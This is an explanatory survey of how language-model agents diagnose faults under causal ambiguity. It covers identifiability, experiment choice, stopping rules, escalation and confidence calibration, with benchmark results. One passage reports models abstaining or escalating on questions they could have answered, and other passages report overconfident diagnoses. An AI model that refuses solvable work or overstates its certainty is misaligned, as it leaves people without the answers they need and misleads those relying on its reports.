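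The same problem occurs in larger systems. If disks affect queries and queries affect the checkout, then disk activity gives no further information about the checkout once the query time is known. This is also true if both effects run the other way, or if the queries affect both the disks and the checkout. Researchers call such a set of causal graphs a Markov equivalence class. Many algorithms that learn causal graphs from data return the whole class, leaving some connections without a direction.

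Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, warn that a fluent explanation can make such a result sound more definite than it is. An agent might, for instance, add an arrow to an ambiguous connection to make the graph easier to read. They argue that agents should help people run formal algorithms and interpret the output, but should not add connections or directions themselves. Some of those algorithms make further assumptions about the shape of the noise, which can let them find a direction that the patterns of independence leave open. The conclusion then depends on the data and on these assumptions, which the agent should report.

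Even when the causal graph is known, the data may not answer a causal question. An effect is identifiable if the graph and unlimited data of the kind observed would determine it. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave twelve language models invented stories with accompanying tables of data and asked them causal questions. For some questions the effect was not identifiable, so the correct answer was to abstain.

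In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and the task concerns the effect of irrigation on soil erosion. Nobody has measured the permeability of the subsoil, which influences both. The subsidy, which statisticians would call an instrument, affects erosion only by changing whether farmers irrigate. An analyst could use it to estimate the average effect by adding an assumption, for example that irrigation has the same effect on every field. The graph alone does not justify that assumption.

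The models were almost perfect at reconstructing the causal graph from the story. They differed much more in recognising when it did not support an answer. On an exam modelled on real datasets, 16 questions required abstention, and each model took the exam three times:

| Model | Correct when an answer was possible | Correct in deciding to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 60% |
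| GLM 5.3 | 96% | 46% |

The first column covers questions with discrete answers, not numerical estimates. Opus and GLM answered nearly all of these correctly, so their difficulty was specific to questions without an identifiable answer. Models often failed on stories built around an instrument, with pass rates in this exam ranging from 31% to 95%. On a harder exam, ten of the twelve models correctly abstained more than 92% of the time for another structure whose effect is not identifiable.

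Some models also abstained when they should not have. The harder exam included graphs where a hidden factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, but an intermediate variable still makes the effect identifiable. Models passed 41% of these questions on average, though GPT-6 Astra passed 87% and made almost no abstention errors on the exam as a whole. A model that abstains whenever there is a hidden factor would fail these questions, and a diagnostic agent that did the same would escalate cases it could solve.

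### How models use evidence that separates the causes

Gogleva and colleagues tested each step of the comparison separately on simulated gene networks. They built 60 systems, each with 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. Every system had one hidden fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that was always on. The names were invented, so knowledge of real biology couldn't help.

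An agent could run up to 31 experiments, in which it raised, lowered or blocked gene activity, or switched on signals, and observed the traits. It then had to name the fault and its type before proposing a treatment. Seven language models each investigated all 60 systems, in 420 sessions.

The researchers could simulate every fault and every available experiment. They counted another fault as a rival if it would produce the same initial traits to within 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. An experiment discriminated between two faults if its predicted results differed by more than 0.10 on at least one trait. This is the signature test with an explicit allowance for noise, and it divided the systems into three groups:

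| Type of system | Number | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous: only the true fault fits the initial traits | 14 | 31% |
| Resolvable: experiments can rule out every rival | 39 | 30% |
| Structural: at least one rival fits every experiment | 7 | 12% |

The cause was identifiable in 53 of the 60 systems, so a lack of evidence cannot explain most of the errors. The models also did no better on systems that started with no competing cause than on those where the ambiguity could be resolved.

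In 43 systems, including four of the structural ones, an experiment could rule out at least one rival cause. Agents chose such experiments only slightly more often than chance, but they ran at least one before diagnosis in 91% of sessions on these systems. Only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were correct. Agents typically ran another 16 experiments after first obtaining this evidence, so it did not come too late to use.

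In one session, the agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to the value expected from the true fault than to the value expected from G008, but none of the differences was large enough to be decisive. The agent ran 14 more experiments and still named G008. It ran a decisive experiment only after submitting that diagnosis. If G008 were the cause, the reading should have been 0.79, but it was 0.60.

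To find out which step was failing, the researchers gave the models single questions based on these investigations. Each question in the table offered two candidate faults:

| What the model received | Correct answers, range across the seven models |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, with each fault's prediction | 97–100% |
| One uninformative result, with each fault's prediction | 30–53% |
| A full experimental log, with each fault's predictions | 88–100% |
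| The same log without the predictions | 51–74% |

When the models were given the predictions, they could interpret a decisive result and even find it in a long log. Every model did worse without the predictions, and two scored 51% and 53%, about what they would have scored by guessing between the two possible faults. The researchers repeated the comparison on logs from a different model and found that the typical drop was the same size.

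The version of the log question with predictions also included a sentence about how much noise to expect. The other version lacked this sentence, which may account for part of the drop. One model, Qwen 3.5, had puzzling results. It correctly identified the fault in 77% of cases when it received logs without candidates, but chose correctly between two candidates only 53% of the time.

In the questions with uninformative evidence, the two predictions differed by at most 0.03, and the prompt explained that deviations of about 0.05 were common. The models still tended to choose the prediction closer to the result rather than report a tie. When the researchers assigned them a working hypothesis, the models abandoned it because of such a result in 5 to 13 of 43 cases. When given the full log and no predictions, they chose the wrong fault about four times in ten but answered "undetermined" only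 once in 301 attempts.

In successful investigations, agents usually tested the true cause in both directions, for example by raising and lowering the activity of the same gene. Agents diagnosed 71% of cases correctly when they did this, compared with 4% when they tested the true cause in only one direction. This may be because opposite changes make the evidence clearer, or because agents that already suspected the right gene tested it more thoroughly.

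A successful treatment was a poor sign of a correct diagnosis, because a change elsewhere in the network could compensate for the fault without removing it. On the 20 systems of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored healthy traits every time but correctly diagnosed only 55% of the faults.

The seven models were older than the best available when the experiment appeared in November 2026, and newer models may make fewer of these errors. Invented gene networks also differ greatly from a shop's servers, where a model can use information about databases from its training.

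### Preparing the predictions in advance

Agents that investigate server outages make similar mistakes. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 investigations and traced wrong diagnoses to omitted evidence, misread evidence and unsupported reasoning. In one case, the agent reached the faulty service but did not inspect its measurements, and instead blamed the service where the symptom had appeared. The researchers added one component to ground the agent's reasoning in evidence and another to verify its conclusions. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, the model and the set of incidents. Better use of evidence can therefore improve diagnosis considerably, but these tests measured whether the agent named the right service, not whether it recognised when the evidence did not separate competing causes.

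A reviewer can check for an undeclared tie between causes by asking whether the evidence would look different if another cause were responsible. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) includes this test as "discriminability" in a six-part checklist for judging whether evidence is sufficient. The other five parts cover timing, frequency, mechanism, source and level of detail. Slow queries could meet those five criteria as evidence that the release is at fault. They began after it went out, they persist, a bad query would cause them, they come from the database, and the claim concerns the database as a whole. But they fail on discriminability because a failing array would also slow the queries.

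The same study describes a related error, in which a model blames one copy of a service although the alerts apply equally to every copy. The copies are in effect an ambiguity group, and the model has no evidence to single one out. Riddell and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for such errors in 3,073 diagnostic records from six open models. Weak support for individual hypotheses was widespread, possibly in part because the task required three hypotheses even when a model had good evidence for only one or two.

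The checklist can show that competing causes fit the evidence equally well, but the reviewer still needs to know what each cause predicts. The gene-network results suggest writing out those predictions before comparing them with the observations, and preferably taking them from a simulator. In the robot experiment described earlier, models diagnosed faults far better with a simulator's predictions but not detectably better with their own. Making a model write down its predictions may discourage it from explaining results after the fact, but there is little evidence that this alone makes its diagnoses more accurate.

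The shop could use a test copy of its database as a simulator. Engineers would test each cause separately and then in pairs by running the new query, slowing down the disks and loading outdated statistics. Each run would fill a column of the signature table with measurements and their normal variation. During an incident, an ordinary program could compare the readings with the table and report which causes still fit equally well, so the language model would not have to estimate whether a difference was larger than the noise.

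Where no test copy exists, records of past incidents can fill some of the gaps. Otherwise the agent has to rely on its own estimates, which it should store as ranges and mark as guesses. If it expects a processor load of 50–80% if the release is the cause and 40–70% if an array is failing, a reading of 62% fits both, so it should record the reading under both causes and favour neither.

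## Choosing the next check and recognising when none will help

When the evidence supports competing causes equally well, the agent needs a check whose result would differ depending on which cause is correct. It can identify such a check from the predictions it has already made. A standard way to rank the possible checks is by expected information gain, the average amount by which a check would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the cause.

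### Expected information gain

Uncertainty here means entropy, in bits:

H = −(sum over the causes of p × log₂ p)

In this formula, p is the probability of each cause. Entropy is 0 when one cause is certain and 1 bit when two causes are equally likely. With the release (A) at 60% and the array (B) at 40%, entropy is 0.97 bits.

Suppose the agent has not yet read the disk-latency sensor, which will be high with probability 0.1 under A and 0.9 under B. The agent can work out both possible outcomes in advance:

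- High reading (probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42): B rises to 0.857, leaving 0.59 bits of uncertainty.
- Low reading (probability 0.58): A rises to 0.931, leaving 0.36 bits.
- Expected uncertainty: 0.42 × 0.59 + 0.58 × 0.36 = 0.46 bits.

The expected gain is 0.97 − 0.46, or about 0.51 bits. The same calculation for two other checks gives:

| Check | Probability of a positive result under A | Under B | Expected uncertainty afterwards | Expected gain |
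|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk latency is high | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.46 bits | 0.51 bits |
| The array's fault alarm is on | 0 | 0.3 | 0.79 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Another graph shows slow queries | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.97 bits | 0 |

Checking the other latency graph would not help, because either result would leave the odds unchanged. The alarm is the only check of the three that could prove a cause, since it never sounds when A is the cause. But it would be silent 88% of the time, and silence would barely change the odds, so checking disk latency is the better choice on average.

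The gain from a check also depends on what the agent already knows. If disk latency is low, reading stock control's response times would gain only another 0.15 bits on average. One possible result, a slow stock-control program, would put A back at 60% and raise the uncertainty from 0.36 to 0.97 bits. The expected gain is never negative, but a single result can leave the agent less sure than before, which may help it avoid a wrong repair.

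These calculations need a prediction for each cause, preferably from the shop's measured fault signatures rather than the model's own estimates. The ranking still covers only the listed causes, so a check that separates A from B well may not help reveal a locked table.

### Rules for continuing and stopping

The diagnostic program that de Kleer and Williams described in 1987 predicts the results of each possible measurement under the surviving candidates and picks the measurement with the lowest expected entropy. After each result, it updates the probabilities and repeats the calculation. This is one-step lookahead, because the program compares single measurements rather than sequences of them. An agent using this rule can stop when one cause's probability passes a chosen threshold, or when no remaining measurement has a positive expected gain.

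The basic rule treats all checks as taking the same time and money. When they don't, an agent can divide each check's gain by the minutes or money it takes. The rule still leaves out the consequences of a wrong repair, which a full decision has to include.

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when to stop repeating one kind of measurement. In Wald's sequential test, the investigator multiplies the likelihood ratios as the readings arrive and stops when the product crosses one of two limits:

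- accept A if the product reaches (1 − b) / a
- accept B if the product falls to b / (1 − a)

Here a is the tolerated chance of accepting A when B is true, and b is the tolerated chance of accepting B when A is true. If the shop sets both at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. One low disk-latency reading gives a ratio of 9, which is between the limits, so the test continues. Two independent low readings give 81, which is above 19, so the test ends.

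The sequential test saves the most readings when each reading is weak evidence. In the earlier example, order-saving times differ only slightly between causes A and B. Wald's test would need about 130 independent readings on average to separate them, while a test with a fixed number of readings would need about 270 for the same error rates.

If every reading has a ratio of exactly 1, however, the product stays at 1 and never reaches either limit. An agent applying Wald's rule to a graph of slow queries would keep reading it forever. The rule handles noise well, but the agent needs a separate stopping condition for ambiguity.

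### Checks that only work together

One-step lookahead can miss a useful pair of checks. Suppose the shop has two storage arrays, and a truncated message reports a fault on one of them without naming it. The agent also doesn't know which array holds the checkout database. If B is true, the faulty array holds the database. If A is true, the fault is on the other array and is unrelated to the checkout.

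Finding out which array has the fault does not by itself help the agent tell the two causes apart, because either array could be faulty under each cause. The same is true of finding out which array holds the database. Each check alone has an expected gain of zero, but together they remove all 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the cause. An agent that stopped when no single check had a positive expected gain would report a structural ambiguity that two lookups could have resolved.

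Preparatory steps have the same problem. Switching on detailed disk logging reveals nothing immediately, so a one-step rule gives it no value, even if the log would separate the causes ten minutes later.

The computation required grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. Twenty available checks form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the best second check may depend on the result of the first. A reasonable compromise is to look one step ahead while that still finds useful checks, then search pairs and preparatory steps before giving up.

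### How current agents choose their checks

Language-model agents often choose checks without calculating the expected gain from each. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026) tested twelve models on a simulated espresso machine with nine possible faults. Each model began with readings from all eight sensors. On every turn it named a fault, chose one of four actions (such as warming up the boiler), and chose one sensor to read afterwards. If the named fault was wrong, the simulator reported the error and returned the new reading. The game ended after ten turns.

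In about half of all turns, the models chose an action that would help confirm their current guess. This was a poor use of a turn, because the simulator reported separately whether the guess was right. By the time the action produced a reading, the simulator had already reported that the guess was wrong.

A language model sorted the actions by whether they were likely to produce evidence about the current guess. Half were unlikely to, but those were not necessarily attempts to test a rival guess. An action that could confirm one fault might also have ruled out others, so the experiment does not show how many actions could distinguish between competing faults.

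The models took longest to find the fault when they were unsure at the start. The researchers measured this uncertainty by how widely a model's first guesses varied when it faced the same fault repeatedly. The models needed 2.5 turns on average when those guesses varied little and 4.9 when they varied a lot. That is about the same as an agent that guesses at random and crosses off each wrong answer, which needs 5.

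The gene-network experiment measured more directly how well agents chose checks. Of the 6,596 experiments agents ran before diagnosis on the relevant systems, 24.1% could separate the true fault from a rival, compared with 19.2% expected from random choice. This comparison is demanding because the agents could not see the simulator's predictions, but it suggests they made little use of the differences between their hypotheses when planning experiments.

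Running more experiments did not make up for this. Gogleva and colleagues compared each model's longer sessions with its shorter ones and found that 26% of the longer sessions ended in a correct diagnosis, against 29% of the shorter ones. The choice of what to test mattered more. In 108 sessions the agent never altered the faulty component, and none of them ended in a correct diagnosis.

### Making the agent justify each measurement

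One remedy is to let the model choose measurements but have an ordinary program enforce rules about how it does so. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic4PDM*, built such a system to diagnose faults in bearings and motors from sensor recordings. Each round has four steps:

1. Declare: the model names the properties of the signal that are still unresolved and could help separate the candidate faults.
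2. Offer: the program lists the tools that measure those properties.
3. Commit: the model selects a batch of tools before seeing any of their results.
4. Execute: the program runs the whole batch and records every result.

The model cannot request a property it has already measured. This stops it from trying one tool after another until a result supports the fault it favours. The rule makes sense for a recording, which doesn't change between measurements. On a live system with noisy readings, it would also forbid the repeated measurements that Wald's test relies on.

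The program also tries each tool on recordings with known faults, one recording for each candidate fault. If the tool identifies every fault correctly, its result on the new recording counts as checked evidence. Otherwise, the model may use the result to form ideas but should not let it overturn other evidence.

On a set of bearing recordings with three possible diagnoses, the full system, using the fairly small model Qwen3.6-27B, was right 47.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 40.0% without the rules for requesting measurements, to 42.6% without the reliability check, and to 36.3% without both. The rules helped, but the full system was still wrong more often than right.

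The system cannot leave a case open. On its last step the model must name a fault, and the program flags the answer unless that fault was on the list before the measurements began and the model completed at least one round of measurements. A diagnosis can meet both conditions even when another fault fits the evidence just as well. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the flag is not an estimate of accuracy.

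### Missing evidence and overlooked evidence

Before asking for another check, an agent should also consider whether it already has the evidence it needs. Dai, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CDEG*, examined 117 wrong diagnoses that Gemini 3 Flash made while investigating 200 hospital cases. For each one, a second model that knew the correct diagnosis judged the evidence collected up to that point:

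| State of the evidence | Wrong diagnoses | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 59 (50%) | The agent had not obtained evidence that would separate the diagnoses |
| Sufficient | 44 (38%) | The evidence already favoured the correct diagnosis |
| Conflicting | 14 (12%) | The evidence supported competing diagnoses and did not settle between them |

More tests might have helped in the first group, but in the second the agent needed to reread its notes. The audit didn't cover whether the missing evidence was available, so it doesn't show how many of the incomplete cases could have been resolved.

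A working agent can't use these labels, because assigning them required knowing the correct answer. CDEG instead compares successful and failed past investigations of the same case to find evidence that separates the right diagnosis from the wrong one. A model then tests each piece by adding it or drawing attention to it, and CDEG keeps the piece only if the model's preferred diagnosis changes. About 30% of the pieces passed this test.

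When an agent is about to give a diagnosis that proved wrong in similar past cases, CDEG looks for the evidence that pointed to the right diagnosis in those cases. If an available action could still obtain some of that evidence, CDEG prompts the agent to take that action. Otherwise, it prompts the agent to reconsider what it has already observed. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 41.5% to 53.0% with both kinds of prompt. It reached 43.5% with only the prompts for missing evidence and 47.5% with only the prompts to reconsider.

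The espresso-machine experiment also showed that an agent can diagnose more accurately without taking a new measurement. McCabe and colleagues had a second model rate the reasoning behind each diagnosis and send back poorly reasoned diagnoses for another attempt. The accuracy of the first diagnosis that Nemotron 120B submitted to the simulator rose from 32% to 65%.

Neither method has an outcome that leaves the diagnosis undecided. If CDEG finds nothing left to obtain or reconsider, the agent's diagnosis stands, even if the evidence still fits a competing diagnosis.

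### Choosing medical tests by cost

Doctors rarely order every test that might be informative, because tests cost money and can delay treatment. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with a short description of the patient, then decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis, with each choice adding to the total cost.

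Microsoft's own system for this exercise, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors who decide together what to request. According to the technology site The Decoder, one member picks the most informative tests and another monitors costs. Their discussion covers roughly the same factors as a calculation of gain per dollar.

The final version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026 and added 325 emergency-department cases. The paper, as quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), reports these results:

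| Cases | MAI-DxO | General physicians |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| Emergency department | 80.3% | 46.8% |

Most of the advantage over the physicians came from the underlying model. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that, in the study, GPT-5 alone correctly diagnosed 78.9% of the difficult cases at an estimated $8,400 each. On those cases, adding MAI-DxO mainly made testing cheaper, saving about $3,000 per case while raising accuracy by about four percentage points. It made almost no difference to cost or accuracy on the emergency cases.

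The exercise cannot show whether a system can recognise when to stop testing. If an agent orders a test that the original case report doesn't mention, the program that supplies the results makes up a plausible result. Every test is therefore available in the *Journal* cases, and each case has a known final diagnosis. In a real hospital, the scanner is sometimes broken or the patient is too ill to be moved.

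### When the search should end

When a system lacks the evidence to separate its hypotheses, more reasoning will not supply it. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of systems that help run online services, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) conclude that such a system must either request another measurement or report that the evidence does not distinguish the remaining hypotheses.

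To decide between these, the agent can go through every check it has not run. A discriminating check keeps the search open if the agent can run it safely, in time and within its permissions. When no such check remains, the agent should escalate. For the slow checkout, the list might look like this:

| Remaining check | Would it separate A from B? | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Another graph of query times | No | Nothing |
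| Disk latency | Yes | Unavailable: the sensor is offline |
| Stress test of the array | Yes | Unsafe: the load could destroy a failing disk |
| The array's full self-test | Yes | Too slow: it takes nine hours |
| Stock control's response times | Yes | No permission to read them |
| Undoing the release to see if the checkout recovers | Yes | No permission to change the live service |

The agent can run only the first of these checks, and that one would not help. The ambiguity is therefore structural for the agent, although five checks could resolve it if someone else ran them. The last column also helps identify whom to ask, since one engineer might be able to reconnect the sensor while another has the authority to undo a release. A self-test marked "too slow" may still be useful. If the agent is allowed to start it safely, it can start the test and escalate immediately.

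Agents often lack permission to run checks that involve changing something. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, 14 only advised people, six could choose their own queries but not change anything, and two could make changes within strict limits. More evidence does not extend an agent's permissions, so an agent that is 99% sure of the cause has no more right to restart a server than it had at 60%. In some cloud services, the decisive records stay in the provider's systems, so even the shop's engineers would have to ask the provider for them.

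An agent could end the search too early if it dismisses every check whose result it cannot predict. In an unfamiliar case, such a check may still separate the competing causes. If the check is quick and safe, the agent should run it and compare the result with past incidents or ask someone who knows the system. The agent should also take its list of checks from a catalogue of the tools and data it can reach, because it may not think of every available check on its own.

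An agent may also stop because it has reached its limit on checks, even though another check might separate the causes. Suppose the limit is 30 and the agent uses all 30 checks on logs that fit both causes, although it had permission to read stock control's response times. It should report that it reached the limit and name the check it left undone, so that a person can allow one more check instead of starting a new investigation.

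The espresso-machine experiment had nine possible faults and allowed one guess per turn, so an agent that crossed off its wrong guesses should have finished by the ninth turn. Some models still reached the ten-turn limit, most often the three with downloadable weights. When the researchers listed the remaining faults in the prompt, those three ran out of turns in fewer than 8% of games. Most of their unfinished games were therefore due to poor record-keeping, not to faults that were impossible to tell apart.

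The opposite mistake is to continue because budget is left. Agentic4PDM does not let its model stop while valid results conflict and the model can still run more tools. This prevents a hasty diagnosis, but it could make the model run tools that cannot settle the conflict. In the checkout case, an agent with 25 checks left but only query graphs to read should escalate immediately.

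## How far the system's confidence can be trusted

When the agent hands the slow checkout problem to an engineer, its report will probably include a figure such as "60% likely to be the release". In the running example, this figure comes from a base rate and Bayes' rule. A language model usually produces its confidence figure in some other way, and how useful the figure is depends on how it was produced.

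### Where the figure comes from

A language model assigns a probability to each token, meaning each word or piece of a word, as it writes. Developers who can read these probabilities can average them over the answer to measure how predictable the wording was to the model. The average can be low just because the model could have written "this morning's release" instead of "the release". It can also be far too high, because a model that reasons before answering has usually settled on a cause by the time it writes the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation for the inflated token probabilities it reports.

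Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage is simpler, works with any model and adds almost no computation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, reports that models tend to give high, round numbers. The number can change with the wording of the request or with what the reader seems to want to hear. The model generates the number the same way it generates other text, so it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

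Developers can also run the same case many times and count how often the answers agree, which measures how stable the answer is. But if a model always names the likelier cause, all 15 runs on the slow checkout will name the release. Agreement will be 100%, even though the probability that the release is the cause is only 60%. The runs agree because they use the same logs and the same base rate.

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* tested this kind of agreement by having GPT-4.1, now an old model, answer 706 questions about medical images 15 times each. The model was right 54.8% of the time on all the questions and 63.8% of the time on the 499 where its answers were most consistent in meaning. Accuracy was higher when the answers agreed, but more than a third of the consistent answers were still wrong.

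Asking several different models removes mistakes peculiar to one of them, but models trained on similar text can share a prior and make the same mistakes. Asking more models also adds no evidence if they are all given the same graph of slow queries.

Developers can train a separate predictor on past cases with known outcomes to estimate how often answers like the agent's current one were right. This estimate can be unreliable when a new case is unlike the past ones. The predictor in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the record of the agent's whole run instead of only its last action. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) also uses the whole run, but builds its estimate from individual claims and the evidence for each, both of which a reviewer can inspect.

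### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy: of the diagnoses it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. To measure this, engineers group past diagnoses by stated confidence and compare each group with what they later found. Suppose the shop has 200 such diagnoses:

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
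| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

(50 × 0 + 50 × 10 + 100 × 15) / 200 = 10 points

Here the agent's lower confidence estimates are reliable, but its higher ones overstate how often it is right. The shop could correct for this by reading "80%" as 70% and "95%" as 80%, provided future incidents resemble past ones.

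A low calibration error doesn't make a confidence figure useful. The agent was right in 145 of the 200 cases, or 72.5%. If it had reported 72.5% confidence in every diagnosis, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have used the figure to decide which diagnoses to double-check.

Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks answers. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The agent in the table scores 0.61, while the constant figure scores 0.5, the same as guessing. King and colleagues found this problem in one of the methods they compared, which looked well calibrated but ranked answers little better than chance.

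Damani and colleagues compared four sources of confidence for answers from the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, after ordinary training on a set of questions. They trained the two predictors on the same kind of question, then also tested everything on six other sets:

| Source of confidence | Calibration error, familiar questions | Calibration error, other questions | AUROC, familiar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
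| Stated percentage | 37 points | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Token probabilities | 36 points | 42 points | 0.72 |
| Simple predictor using the model's internal state | 10 points | 38 points | 0.55 |
| Second language model trained as a predictor | 7 points | 24 points | 0.66 |

Token probabilities were much too high but ranked the answers best, so rescaling them might have made them useful. The stated percentage did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Both predictors were fairly well calibrated on familiar questions but much worse on unfamiliar ones. A team that trains a predictor on last year's incidents should expect its calibration to worsen similarly after moving to a new database.

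### Confidence during a long investigation

An agent may state its confidence many times before it finishes. Lin and colleagues asked four models at every step how likely they were to succeed in the end. Two looked up answers to questions in at most six steps, and two carried out simulated household tasks in at most 50. The table shows average stated confidence minus the actual success rate:

| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
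|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | +30 points | +83 points |

All four models were badly overconfident late in a run, although Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 readings. On the household tasks, successful runs tended to finish early, so the runs still going near step 50 were mostly heading for failure, but the models didn't lower their forecasts to match. For Qwen3.5-9B, a forecast based only on the number of steps taken had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for the model's own forecast. Llama's forecast had an AUROC of 0.29, so it tended to be more confident in the runs that failed.

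Averaging calibration error over a whole run can hide overconfidence late in the run. For Qwen2.5-32B, early underconfidence partly cancelled later overconfidence, so the combined calibration error was a moderate 12.5 points. Correcting for the combined error reduced it to about 3 points but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

These tasks are not diagnoses, and three of the four models are small or old. Still, a shop should test its agent's confidence separately for short and long investigations. If the agent reports 90% confidence after 28 of its 30 permitted checks, the number of checks may be a better guide to whether the diagnosis is correct than the reported confidence.

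Multiplying the confidence of each step does not give a reliable confidence for the whole investigation, because the steps depend on one another. Suppose two steps both succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 50% is calibrated for each step, and the product is 25%, but both steps succeed 50% of the time. Similarly, an agent that reads the wrong server's logs at the start of an investigation can get every later step wrong.

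A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%), but its calibration error was twice as large. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a radiology test that penalises confident errors but not "I don't know". Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, but Claude Fable 5 led the main ranking, which was based on how reliable and safe the answers were.

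### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Part of the overconfidence comes from training. Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-supported answer, and admitting uncertainty gets the same reward as being wrong.

Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty for misplaced confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

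Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of a forecast. Suppose the agent names the release, which has a 60% chance of being the cause:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.24 |

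The average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence equals the real chance p of being right. The agent therefore also gets a higher average reward by naming the likelier cause, since naming the array at 40% would give only 0.16.

A logarithmic penalty also favours accurate confidence, but it would not work because it has no upper limit. Naming the release as the cause with 60% confidence would score −0.07 on average, while naming an obviously wrong cause, such as the office printer, with 0% confidence would score 0, so the model would learn to give obviously wrong answers.

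To test the reward, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, two thirds of which were missing some or all of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Calibration error was 3 points, compared with 37 after ordinary training, and accuracy was about the same (62.1% against 63.0%). Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error only to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

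On the six other sets of questions, the error was still 21 points. When the researchers collected the model's different answers to one of these questions, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%, even though only one could be right. In the checkout case, such a model might report 70% confidence that the release was the cause in one run and 70% confidence that the array was the cause in another.

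*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses while it reasons. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) extends it to every step of an agent's run, using a similar reward that compares each forecast with the final outcome.

### What a calibrated 60% leaves out

If this training worked perfectly, the checkout agent would still report 60% for the release. Imagine 100 incidents like this one, 60 caused by a release and 40 by the array. One agent sees only the graphs of slow queries. Another can also read stock control's response times:

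| | Agent with query graphs only | Agent that also reads stock control |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 60% for the release, every time | 93% for the release in 58 cases, 86% for the array in 42 |
| Correct if it names the likelier cause | 60 | 90 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |

Both agents are perfectly calibrated, but only one has learned anything about the individual incidents. The other agent's 60% is correct on average but gives no information about today's slowdown. A calibration test cannot detect this difference because it only compares confidence figures with outcomes.

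The agent should therefore report its uncertainty about the cause separately from the weight of evidence behind it. For the slow checkout, the two lines might read:

- Probability: release 60%, array 40%, the same as the base rate.
- Evidence from this incident: both causes predict everything observed, and the agent has run no discriminating check.

The second line would also show when two strong results conflict, which neither a percentage nor a range of probabilities shows. An engineer would then know to look for a mistake in one of the checks, or for two faults.

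Current models often overstate the evidence even when they identify the right cause. In the accident-report test by Bi and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the official cause in 84% of cases but overstated the evidence in 91% of its answers.

### When the system ranks causes

Many diagnostic systems score and rank possible causes. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl et al., 2026) describes such a system for software faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Several analysts, all running Claude Sonnet 5, investigate each incident in separate sessions using different methods. Another session rates their hypotheses on five criteria, including how well each fits the evidence and how clearly it differs from the alternatives. A fixed formula combines these ratings with the number of analysts who proposed each hypothesis. The researchers left out the analysts'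 own confidence because language models are poorly calibrated.

Two engineers who knew how each fault had been fixed rated the system's top three hypotheses for each of 12 past incidents. Across all 36 hypotheses, the correlation between the system's score and the engineers' average rating was only 0.02. A higher score therefore did not mean that a hypothesis was more likely to be right than a lower-scoring one from another incident.

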